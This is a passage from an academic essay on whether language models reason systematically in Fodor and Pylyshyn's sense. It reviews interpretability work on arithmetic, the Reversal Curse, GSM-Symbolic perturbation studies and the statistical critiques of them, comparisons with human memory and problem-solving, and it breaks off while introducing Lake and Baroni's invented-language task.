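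The second path is a small lookup table. It needs only 100 combinations of last digits to handle numbers of any size, or 55 if order doesn't matter. Order doesn't seem to matter here, because the component for 6 and 9 also responds when the 9 comes first. The same component is also active far outside arithmetic problems. In a table of astronomical observations, it helps predict the minute at which a measurement ends. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year, 1995, because the volumes count from 1959 (1959 + 36 = 1995). When the researchers swapped in the component for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. So a memorised item can still take part in many different computations, unlike the nodes in Fodor and Pylyshyn's simplified machine.

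Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons when the same problems are written as bare symbols, Python code or word problems. They identified the important neurons for each format separately. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, and the shared neurons followed the same kinds of rule in all three formats.

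Naganna and colleagues then collected pairs of numbers that a model handled correctly in one format and incorrectly in another. This is close to the test needed to tell a missing ability from a failure caused by wording. When they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one, the model gave the right answer in more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits for each format.

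The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the copied activity comes from layers that already contain the answer, and the transfer may simply carry the answer across. It does show that the failed run could turn the right internal state into the right answer. The fault lay earlier, in how the network extracted the numbers and the operation from a word problem or a line of code. A model with this kind of fault can do the sum, but it looks punctate when a test uses a single format.

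### Adults also use more than one method

People do not add by a single rule either. In 1996 Jo-Anne LeFevre, Gregory Sadesky and Jeffrey Bisanz asked adults how they had solved a series of single-digit additions. The adults reported remembering the answer about 70% of the time. Otherwise they reported counting or working from a sum they knew, such as treating 7 + 8 as 7 + 7 plus 1. These procedures were slower and produced more errors, and people used them more for larger sums. Jamie Campbell and Qilin Xue found in 2001 that both Canadian and Chinese students also used procedures for larger subtractions and divisions. According to Robert Siegler's work with children, a child gives the remembered answer if it comes to mind strongly enough, and otherwise falls back on a method such as counting.

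So if reasoning required one uniform procedure, most adults would not count as reasoning when they add 7 + 8. Their arithmetic is still systematic because someone who has forgotten the answer can count it out, and counting works for any pair of numbers. Llama 3 has no such fallback when it must answer in a single token, so if its rules give 158 too little support, it gets the answer wrong. A model that can write out intermediate steps is in a better position.

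*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests that some models switch between methods as well. It proposes a formula for how accuracy depends on the length of the numbers, which fitted two of three models on ordinary addition but failed completely for Gemini Pro, whose errors were erratic. When the researchers made all three models split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure, the formula fitted Gemini Pro too. They suspect Gemini Pro had been using different algorithms for different lengths.

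The failures of stronger models also look most like the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn described when the sums are long. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested several leading models of 2025 and found that all of them did poorly as the numbers grew longer. Two kinds of mistake made up 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. One kind is a wrong carry in a borderline case, where two digits add up to 9 or 10. These mistakes behave like slips, in that the model seems to have the same small chance p of going wrong at each borderline carry. It therefore gets a sum with n such carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 67% if p is 2% and n is 20.

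In the other kind of mistake, the model misaligns the two numbers, so that it combines the wrong digits. These errors often recur at regular intervals as the numbers get longer, probably because many models process long numbers in chunks of several digits. As a result, a model can do worse at one length than at a greater one. Complexity can't explain this, because longer sums are not easier, though a defender of the models could still blame a limit on input and call the errors a matter of performance rather than competence. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought nobody would ever meet a mind that could simplify conjunctions with two or four members but not with three, and a model that fails at one length but manages a greater one resembles such a mind.

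## Facts learned in one direction only

Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined an animal that could see aRb but not bRa, and they expected that no such animal existed. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) described a failure in language models that looks much like this. It showed that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B. Such a model might learn that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space and still be unable to name her when asked who the first woman in space was.

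### Invented composers and real mothers

Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities so that no model could have read about them. Thirty facts put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"), and thirty others put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). The researchers reworded each fact 30 times, keeping the name and description in the same order. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the sentences, which means they trained the finished model further on them.

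When a question followed the order used in training, the largest GPT-3 gave exactly the right answer for 96.7% of the description-first facts and 50.0% of the name-first ones, whose answers are descriptions and so harder to reproduce word for word. When the question reversed the order, it scored 0.1% and 0.0%. In twelve runs across four sizes of model, the probabilities given to the correct name and to a random name never differed significantly. In one run, they were typically about 1 in 35,000 for the correct name and 1 in 29,000 for a random one. Berglund and colleagues also found no improvement when they tried 40,000 sentences, a Llama model, or extra facts that appeared in both orders, which might have taught the model that order doesn't matter.

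"The Reversal Curse" tested GPT-4 on real facts by asking it to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. GPT-4 named 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it named the child in only 33% of these pairs, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

The two percentages are not directly comparable. The 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly when given the child, and choosing pairs this way always makes that direction look better. But GPT-3.5 and the first Llama models weren't used to choose the pairs, and they also did much better from child to parent. So the asymmetry is probably real, but its cause is less certain than with the invented celebrities. The researchers didn't know how often each order occurred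 in the training text, and a parent's name may be a rarer and weaker cue. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

### Understanding, inferring and recalling

"John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" describe different situations, so someone who learns the first should not conclude the second. "A is B" and "B is A" state the same fact, and inferring the second from the first is a step in reasoning. (With parents, the relation must also change, so "A's mother is B" becomes "B's child is A.") Recalling a fact of this kind when given only A or only B is a matter of memory. Someone asked only "Who composed 'Abyssal Melodies'?" must recall the fact about Uriah Hawthorne before they can reason from it.

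Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand covers understanding and inference. Their tape machine could have a rule that writes "B is A" whenever "A is B" appears on the tape. But the two conditions for a classical architecture don't specify how an expression gets from the machine's memory onto the tape. A printed phone book, for example, has structured entries, but finding the owner of a number means going through them one by one. The search is slow but possible, because the number is part of the entry. A classical memory might likewise make reverse recall slow, but only some further obstacle would make it impossible. GPT-3's score of zero is therefore a clue to how it stores facts, even if it isn't a failure of inference.

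GPT-3 seems to have had the other two abilities. After fine-tuning, the same model answered questions about one group of celebrities from their descriptions and about the other group from their names, so it could handle sentences of both forms. To test the inference, Berglund and colleagues put the fact in the prompt, after three worked examples, and asked for it in the opposite order. They tested four sizes of GPT-3 in both orders, and seven of the eight scores were 100%, while the other was 96.67%.

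This test is easy, since a model can pass it by copying whichever part of the sentence is missing from the question. But if that copying rule works no matter who the sentence is about, it is a rule for reversing identities that doesn't depend on content.

### Why one-way training leaves no way back

A model trained to predict the next word learns to estimate

p(text) = p(word 1) × p(word 2 | word 1) × p(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

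where the bar means "given". Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director" raises the probability of "director" given "Daphne Barrington". No factor in the product is the probability of "Daphne Barrington" given "director", so nothing in this sentence directly trains the reverse prediction, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic". It may add information about the film to the model's representation of Daphne, but it has no reason to add information about Daphne to the representation of the film.

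In a much simplified model, facts are stored in a table of weights with a row for each cue and a column for each answer. Training on name-first facts raises the entry in Daphne's row under "director". Answering a reverse question uses the "director" row, where the entries for names are still zero, so Daphne and Uriah tie. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a similar result: after training on forward facts alone, the right answer to a reverse question scores no higher than any wrong one. This fits the results for GPT-3, where the correct name scored no higher than a random one.

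This doesn't yet explain why a model that has seen many facts in both orders fails to learn the general rule and apply it to new facts. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, studied that question with artificial facts. They divided the entities into two groups and trained small transformers on both directions of every fact about the first group, but on only one direction of each fact about the second. They then tested the transformers on the missing direction. At first, they gave each entity a single representation of its own, with no name attached, and the transformers learned to reverse facts very well. With 50,000 entities in the first group, the transformers scored about 0.95 on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first.

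When Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-part name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy fell to 0.0%. They suggest this happened because a transformer recognises the subject of a sentence in its lower layers but predicts the object in its upper layers, so nothing ensures that Mary Stone has the same representation as a subject and as a predicted object. Fodor and Pylyshyn made almost the same complaint about networks that treat John-as-subject and John-as-object as separate primitives.

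Similar names cause a second problem. Let a and b be the representations of two people, and α and β the patterns of neural activity that produce them. One training step changes a by

−η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

where L is the model's error and η is the size of the step. The first term is the correction meant for a, and the second is part of the correction meant for b. The more the patterns overlap, the larger the second term. If two people share a surname, learning about one can therefore disturb what the model has stored about the other.

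### Training in both directions

If the training objective causes models to learn facts in one direction only, a different objective should help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks. On one reversal task, GLM got about 80% right and Llama got 0%. A fine-tuning method based on this finding raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

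Another remedy is to change the training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact in the backwards version. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They argue that more ordinary text won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order, even across the whole internet. *Rethinking the Reversal Curse of LLMs* adds reordered sentences and question-answer pairs to the training data.

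All of these methods improve behaviour, but they may do so by storing each fact twice. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models that were trained to restore hidden words and did well on reversal. The models succeeded only if they had been explicitly trained to predict the entity that a reverse question asks for. The researchers found little sign of a single representation that served both directions, and the evidence fitted two separate entries better. If facts are stored twice, these methods would add the missing entries without explaining why the ability to recall a fact in one direction should come with the ability to recall it in reverse. A new fact seen in only one direction would still be missing in the other.

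Wang and Sun gave each entity the same representation as subject and as object by making the model predict the next entity's internal representation instead of its name. The model learned to reverse facts it had seen in one direction only, and it did better still when a special memory layer kept similar names apart. But the researchers had to specify in the design where the entities were and that each name belonged to exactly one entity. So a transformer can learn the general rule, but so far only with a good deal of built-in information.

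### Recognising an answer that a model cannot produce

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, repeated the experiment with the invented celebrities, but also offered the models four possible answers. Their results for the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights were as follows.

| Order in training | The question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
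| Name first | the name | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | the description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | the description | 86.1% | 31.4% |
| Description first | the name | 4.9% | 28.1% |

(For open questions, the score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response. Guessing among four options gives 25%.)

A model that had learned facts stated with the name first could rarely produce the name from the description, but it usually picked the right name from a list. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the model understands that the name and the description refer to the same person. A less generous explanation is that the list gives the model the names, so it can start from each one, recall its description in the trained direction, and choose the name whose description matches the question.

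The description-first facts support this explanation. The model could produce the name when given the description, but it did little better than chance when it had to pick the name from four options. Lin and colleagues asked other fine-tuned models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, and most of the facts they wrote began with a name, which is the wrong order for recalling description-first facts. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed a certain symphony, but it wrote that Xavier Pendleton, another of the options, had composed it, and chose him.

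### What reasoning models recover

Later models still do worse on reverse questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Their direct questions asked for the item that came later in the text, and the reverse questions asked for the earlier one. They counted a fact as known in a given direction only if the model got two phrasings of the question right in more than half of its attempts. To set aside facts that a model had never learned, they first checked whether it could supply the fact after reading the preceding text. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5 met the criterion for 82.9% of the remaining facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse.

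The 9-point gap is far smaller than GPT-3's, but the tests are not equivalent. A fact in Wikipedia may also appear in the opposite order elsewhere in the training text, whereas the invented facts appeared in only one order. The smaller gap may therefore mean only that GPT-5 was trained on more text. When the stronger models failed to recall a fact in at least one direction, they failed in both directions only 15% to 30% of the time. In the remaining cases, they recalled it in one direction only. Because the models had repeated attempts, it is unlikely that most of these failures were chance errors.

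GPT-5 gained 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones when reasoning was switched on, which let it write out intermediate steps. The gap between the two shrank from 9 points to 2. Google's smaller Gemma 3 models, which have no special training for reasoning, did not benefit in the same way when Calderon and colleagues told them to think step by step. The models' answers became more varied and less reliable.

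Surprisingly, reasoning can help a model answer questions that need no deduction. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with no reasoning, so extra computation helps even when the text carries no information. The content of the model's actual reasoning helps more. When the researchers gave the model a short list of related facts from that reasoning, it gained most of the benefit of reasoning without having to reason again. But the model may invent some of these facts, which makes a false answer more likely.

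The written reasoning also tended to list candidate answers, which could let a model answer a reverse question by recalling facts in the forward direction. Asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester, a model can list bands from the city and recall where each one first played. Once it has written down the fact about Oasis, it can easily reverse it, because the fact is now in its context. If reasoning closes the gap this way, it should fail when the candidates are too many or too obscure to list. That would fit the results of Lin and colleagues, whose models did no better overall on description-first facts when they wrote down a fact before choosing. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't search their memory as well as they could by default, and that further training can improve this.

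### Word pairs in human memory

Psychologists have studied the same question in people. In a typical experiment, a person studies pairs of unrelated words, such as "lamp" and "river", and then has to recall one word of a pair when shown the other. According to Kahana's *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, the vast majority of early experiments found no significant difference between forward and backward recall.

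Equal average recall in both directions could come from one shared memory or two separate ones, so experimenters test each pair twice. Suppose someone recalls 60 of 100 pairs in each direction. If the directions were independent, the person should recall about 36 pairs both ways, but if they depended on a single memory, the number should be close to 60. Caplan (2006) reports that success in one direction predicts success in the other almost as well as it predicts success on a second test in the same direction. Aenugu and Huber caution that averaging over people and word pairs can create false symmetry, since a person with a good memory will do well on both tests.

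Many experiments also gave people accidental practice in the backward direction or showed them both items at once. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, avoided both flaws and still found symmetry. Their experiment is the closest human parallel to Berglund and colleagues' experiment.

The symmetry doesn't extend to everything people memorise. *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists* (Kahana and Caplan, 2002) found that people recalled words better in the forward direction when they had studied triples or longer lists. Reciting the alphabet backwards is harder for the same reason. *The effect of semantic relatedness on associative asymmetry in memory* tested 30 related and 30 unrelated pairs in up to eight rounds, and found that recall in each direction could change separately when the words were related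 in meaning. This matters for the comparison because a celebrity and a parent are also related. A forum post, *How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse*, predicts that people would also find it easier to name a minor celebrity's parent than to name the celebrity when given the parent.

People therefore sometimes recall things better in one direction than the other, but none of these experiments found that people completely lacked backward recall, as GPT-3 did. A test of reasoning can't require equal recall in both directions, because anyone who has trouble reciting a poem backwards would fail it.

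### Reasoning from stored facts

Recall from either end is the only one of the three abilities that the evidence shows to be missing. The fine-tuned models could not recall facts in reverse, and most of the later ones are worse at reverse recall than at forward recall. The experiments give no reason to think that the models couldn't understand both orders, and the models could draw the inference when the premise was in the prompt. So the reversal curse is poor evidence that language models lack the systematicity Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

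Critics can reply that a reasoner must also draw inferences from what it remembers. Wang and Sun give the example of a model that has stored that X equals 5, Y equals 3, and X plus Y equals Z. To work out Z without writing anything down, the model has to add 5 and 3 and then get from "8 is Z" to "Z is 8". Standard transformers failed completely at such problems, while the design that could reverse facts solved them. One-way storage can therefore block an inference that the same kind of model could easily make if it wrote out its steps. A test that allows no written steps will count this as a failure to reason, although the cause is how the model stores facts.

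## Mathematics word problems with changed names, numbers and clauses

Models can normally write out their steps when solving school word problems, so their failures are harder to blame on one-way memory or on having to answer in a single token. Word problems also form natural clusters, because the names and numbers can change while the method stays the same. The best-known collection, GSM8K, has more than 8,000 problems that need only the four basic operations. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of its test problems, but the set had been public since 2021, so the problems might have been in the models' training data.

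### Turning one problem into a cluster

To get around this, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. A template keeps the outline of a problem but replaces the names and numbers with slots, and it adds conditions that keep the answer sensible. A short invented template might read:

> NAME bakes X rolls, gives Y to a neighbour and packs the rest in bags of Z. How many bags does NAME fill?

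The answer is (X − Y) ÷ Z, provided Z divides X − Y exactly. The table shows three instances and then the first one again with an irrelevant clause added.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First instance | Mira bakes 38 rolls, gives 2 to a neighbour and packs the rest in bags of 6. | 6 |
| New name | Tomas bakes 38 rolls, gives 2 to a neighbour and packs the rest in bags of 6. | 6 |
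| New numbers | Mira bakes 73 rolls, gives 9 to a neighbour and packs the rest in bags of 8. | 8 |
| Irrelevant clause | Mira bakes 38 rolls, six of them a little darker than the others, gives 2 to a neighbour and packs the rest in bags of 6. | 6 |

Anyone who can solve Mira's problem should be able to solve Tomas's, because the arithmetic is the same. The version with new numbers needs the same method, but 73 − 9 is slightly harder than 38 − 2, so a wrong answer might come from the calculation. In the last version, a solver who subtracts the six darker rolls will fill only five bags.

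### What GSM-Symbolic found in 2024

Mirzadeh and colleagues filled in each template 50 times. This gave them 5,000 problems, or 50 versions of the same 100-problem test. They gave the test to 25 models, showing each one eight solved examples and asking it to work step by step. These are the average scores of four of the models, all now outdated:

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
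|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Scores also varied from one version of the test to another. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. When only the names changed, the scores varied less, and a model's score on the original problems was close to the middle of the range. Changing the numbers lowered the scores and spread them out more.

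The extra clauses in the fourth and fifth columns do affect the answer. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that gets cheaper after 10 minutes. The harder versions add a further price cut after 25 minutes, and then a 25% discount on bills over $10. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed for differences in complexity, so a mind that solves the short version but fails the long one would be consistent with their argument.

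Adding irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190. Showing the main models in this experiment eight solved instances of the same problem without the clause didn't help, although some weaker models improved a good deal. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

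Even in 2024, the strongest models did not fit this description very well. New names and numbers did not change GPT-4o's average score, and o1-preview did as well with two more clauses as without them. Only the irrelevant clauses clearly lowered every model's score.

### How much the scores should vary by chance

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that the variation between versions was not unusual. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 100 problems independently, its score has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3 points. About two-thirds of its scores should fall between 87 and 93, and the best and worst of 50 scores will typically be about 13 points apart. At 50% accuracy the standard deviation rises to 5 points, so harder problems will usually produce more variation whether or not the model reasons.

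Gemma2-9B actually varied less than this calculation predicts. At an average of 79.1%, its scores should have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, but the reported figure is 3.0. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because problems from the same template are related. If pₜ is the model's chance of solving an instance of template t, the variance of its score is

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + p₁₀₀(1 − p₁₀₀)

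and a template that the model always solves, or never solves, adds nothing to it. A model that always solved 79 templates and never solved the other 21 would score 79 on every version. Gemma2-9B was somewhere between that extreme and a model that finds every template equally uncertain. The variation that Mirzadeh and colleagues found alarming is therefore smaller than it would be if Gemma2-9B's successes were scattered evenly over the templates.

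In a later edition of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that this standard is too low. They argued that someone who understands a problem should solve every renamed version of it, and someone who doesn't should solve none. In their results for individual problems, Gemma2-9B failed some renamed versions of problems it had solved in the original. This good reply comes close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for whole clusters. But it counts every slip against the model, and a solver who understands a problem can still fail a few renamed versions by misreading a line.

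The fall in average scores is also uncertain. Each model's score on the original problems comes from only 100 items, so at 90% accuracy it could easily be 3 points too high or too low. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated this score as exact when they tested for significance. Ivanova and colleagues allowed for the error and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Of the other four, three did worse on the new problems and one did better. One of the three declines and the only improvement are doubtful, because the published table gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version scores on the new problems that match to the last decimal, and does the same for Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version. This looks like a copying error. When Ivanova and colleagues compared seven largely unrelated models as a group, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

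### Whether the new numbers were harder

Even a real decline could come from harder arithmetic rather than weaker reasoning. In the example template in *GSM-Symbolic*, the original problem has 62 toys in total, while the new versions have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two of the models make mistakes in additions of different lengths. They then estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in the problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers near the original ones, and 82.1% of the time with the larger numbers. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test. But the estimate covers only one template, and for Llama3-8B it gave a difference of less than one point.

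Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked the whole set and found that its numbers are systematically larger than those in the original problems. They also reran 20 of the open models and analysed the results with a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others. Performance changed significantly for eight models, but for four of them the change was no longer significant once they accounted for the size of the numbers.

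Długosz and colleagues then varied how the eight models had to present their solutions. Phi-2 no longer did worse on the new problems when it could write a short program for a computer to run, which suggests that its errors were in arithmetic. Gemma-2b improved when it first had to list the quantities in the problem, so it may have been matching numbers to the wrong quantities. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they found no better explanation than learned patterns.

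Having the model write a program does not always help. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that a method based on generated code was the least robust of those it compared on the same problems. Running a program avoids arithmetic mistakes, but the answer can still be wrong if the program misrepresents the problem.

Arithmetic errors explain much less of the drop in accuracy caused by extra clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma2-9B's solutions and found that 97.1% were correct even on problems with two more clauses. If such a problem takes six calculations, about 84% of the solutions should contain no arithmetic error (0.971⁶ ≈ 0.84). The model solved only 41.8%, so most of its failures must have come from setting up the wrong calculation. This shows that the model had trouble with longer problems, but not that it could solve some long problems while failing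 others of the same form.

### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

Earlier experiments in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) changed the rules of a task instead of the details. They compared ordinary tasks with "counterfactual" variants, such as addition in base 9. The sum 36 + 47 is 83 in base 10 but 84 in base 9, where 6 + 7 makes one nine with four left over. Adding and carrying work the same way in both bases, but almost all the sums in a model's training text are in base 10.

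*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes 11 tasks whose usual rules were changed, tested on models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2. The models did consistently worse on the changed versions than on the originals, though usually better than chance. A separate check showed that GPT-4 generally understood the changed rules, so it was not simply overlooking them. The results suggest that the models combine a general skill with habits tied to the usual conditions.

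A drop in average accuracy on the variants doesn't clearly show a lack of systematicity. Models have had less practice with the variants than with the ordinary tasks, and the average can't distinguish lack of practice from lack of ability. A person who has added in base 10 since childhood would also be slower and less accurate in base 9, despite knowing how to add.

### What results for each template would show

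If new names and numbers lower a model's average accuracy from 90% to 80%, the model could be making more occasional slips on every template, failing a further tenth of the templates completely, or failing particular versions of many templates while solving others. Only the last pattern would count against systematicity, and the average doesn't distinguish it from the other two.

Comparing results for each template over repeated runs could distinguish these possibilities. If the model gets all 50 instances of a template right, or all 50 wrong, that is consistent with systematicity. If it fails the same few instances of the problem about the rolls every time, the examiner can look for what they have in common. If those instances have the larger numbers, that would suggest the model is making arithmetic errors.

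The original experiment can't support this analysis. For nearly all the models, Mirzadeh and colleagues took the most probable next word at every step, so each wording got one fixed answer. Gemma2-9B's failures on renamed problems could therefore be either slips or gaps.

### How an irrelevant clause misleads a model

Of the results in *GSM-Symbolic*, the drop in accuracy caused by irrelevant clauses has held up best against criticism. Ivanova and colleagues found that the drop was significant for every model. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released these problems, so Qu and Gomes (2026) built their own set in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024, solved 95.0% of the problems without an extra clause and 78.0% with an irrelevant one. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 55.6%. That is about half the drop that Mirzadeh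 and colleagues reported for the same model, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the wording of the clauses and the prompt.

Qu and Gomes also wrote neutral clauses that contained the same numbers but suggested no calculation. Llama-3.3-70B scored 89.8% with these clauses and 94.1% with neutral clauses that had no numbers, so it was not just using every number in the problem. An extra number lowered its score by about 5 points, and the score fell another 12 when the clause also seemed relevant.

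To find out where the error arises, Qu and Gomes examined the network's activity at the point where the model gives its answer. In the early layers, a simple classifier could recognise names and objects from the story, but its accuracy fell to about chance at layer 22 of 80. Information about the operations remained, information about the numbers appeared at layer 40, and the answer emerged in later layers. They interpret this as four stages: the network removes the story, selects the operations, inserts the numbers and calculates. If that is right, it would help explain why changing the names lowers accuracy so little. The evidence for these stages comes mostly from problems that the model could solve without writing out its working, and it could solve only about a quarter of the problems that way.

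They then took problems that the model solved with a neutral clause but failed with a distracting one, and copied the network's activity for the words of the question from the successful run into the failed one. In layers up to 22, this fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. The model had apparently settled on the wrong operations between those layers. When two problems differed only in their numbers, the effect of copying dropped sharply at layer 40 instead, so the method distinguishes a change of clause from a change of numbers.

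Within those layers, Qu and Gomes identified 134 attention heads that pushed the model away from using the irrelevant clause. Doubling these heads' output corrected 51% of the failures. Doubling the output of about as many heads chosen at random from other layers corrected 19%. This suggests that roughly a fifth of the failures were so marginal that an unrelated change could reverse them, which makes them look more like slips than like a missing ability.

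In 720 of the failures, the model visibly used the irrelevant number, and all 720 came from just 37 templates, an average of about 19 each. The model's reasoning was therefore bad but fairly systematic, since a clause that misled it once tended to mislead it again when the names and numbers changed.

### Whether people would do better

The argument against language models assumes that people would pass the tests that models fail. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that nobody would expect such variation from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics. They acknowledge that people make mistakes too, but believe that they make very few on problems this simple. Ivanova and colleagues reply that people miscopy numbers and make arithmetic mistakes, but neither group gives measurements.

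Psychologists have found that people take shortcuts even with ordinary word problems. In 1995, Mary Hegarty, Richard Mayer and Christopher Monk compared successful and unsuccessful solvers. They concluded that unsuccessful solvers tend to build a solution from the numbers and keywords in the text, while successful solvers first form a model of the situation. A person who subtracts whenever a problem contains the word "left" is using the same kind of heuristic that critics attribute to language models.

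Testing people on the altered problems would also show which ones are fair. One problem is to work out what Liam should pay now for his school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291, which is a plain mistake. Another is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39 instead of $60. A person might well do the same, assuming that the donation is relevant.

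### Newer models

Later studies have found that the strongest models handle changes of wording well, but not every kind of alteration. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 problems as *GSM-Symbolic*, with up to five levels of severity for each kind of change. It tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small open model Phi-4-mini. The stronger models handled paraphrases, typing errors and layout changes well. Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant and excess text well, while GPT-4o mini fell below 80% of its normal accuracy on those changes.

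All four models fell below that threshold when the problem included conflicting instructions, such as an order to disregard part of the task. This is weak evidence about reasoning, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Their failures on questions with an impossible premise are stronger evidence. The models tended to calculate an answer instead of pointing out that the question had none, although they were good at noticing when a problem left out essential information.

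Irrelevant information can still mislead reasoning models. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) includes a conversation in which OpenAI's o3 tries to use irrelevant sentences that contain numbers. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of frontier models that lost accuracy on competition problems after changes such as new names or added distractions. Because these examples were selected, they show that such failures occur but not how common they are.

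*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested more recent models on problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, after applying 13 transformations to them. Most of the transformations disrupt the form of the text without changing the names or numbers. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some open models, including versions of Qwen3, dropped to zero on the most heavily distorted texts. All the models handled substitutions of meaning, the transformations closest to a change of names, relatively well. The large differences between leading models suggest that this kind of fragility depends more on how developers train a model than on the basic network design the models probably share.

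## An invented language learned by people and by a trained network

Neither side in the dispute over altered word problems had measured how people would do on them. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) compared people with a neural network on a different task, giving both the same test in an invented language. They concluded that the network was as systematic as the people and that this answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

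### Four colour words and three function words

An instruction in the invented language stands for a row of coloured discs. Four of the language's seven words name colours, and the other three act on the words around them. Lake and Baroni shuffled the words and colours for each participant, so this table shows one possible version.

| Word | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug, zup | name red, green, blue and yellow | dax → red |
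| fep | repeats the colour before it three times | dax fep → red red red |
| blicket | puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it | wif blicket dax → green red green |
| kiki | swaps what stands on its left with what stands on its right | dax kiki lug → blue red |

Participants worked out the meanings from 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then laid out discs for ten new instructions. One colour word (zup here) appeared only by itself in the examples, so nobody saw "zup fep" there, but anyone who understands "dax fep" should be able to work it out. This resembles Evans's test with a newly taught name.

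Goodale and Mascarenhas later used a query of the following kind, which shows how much a single instruction can demand:

> dax blicket zup kiki zup fep

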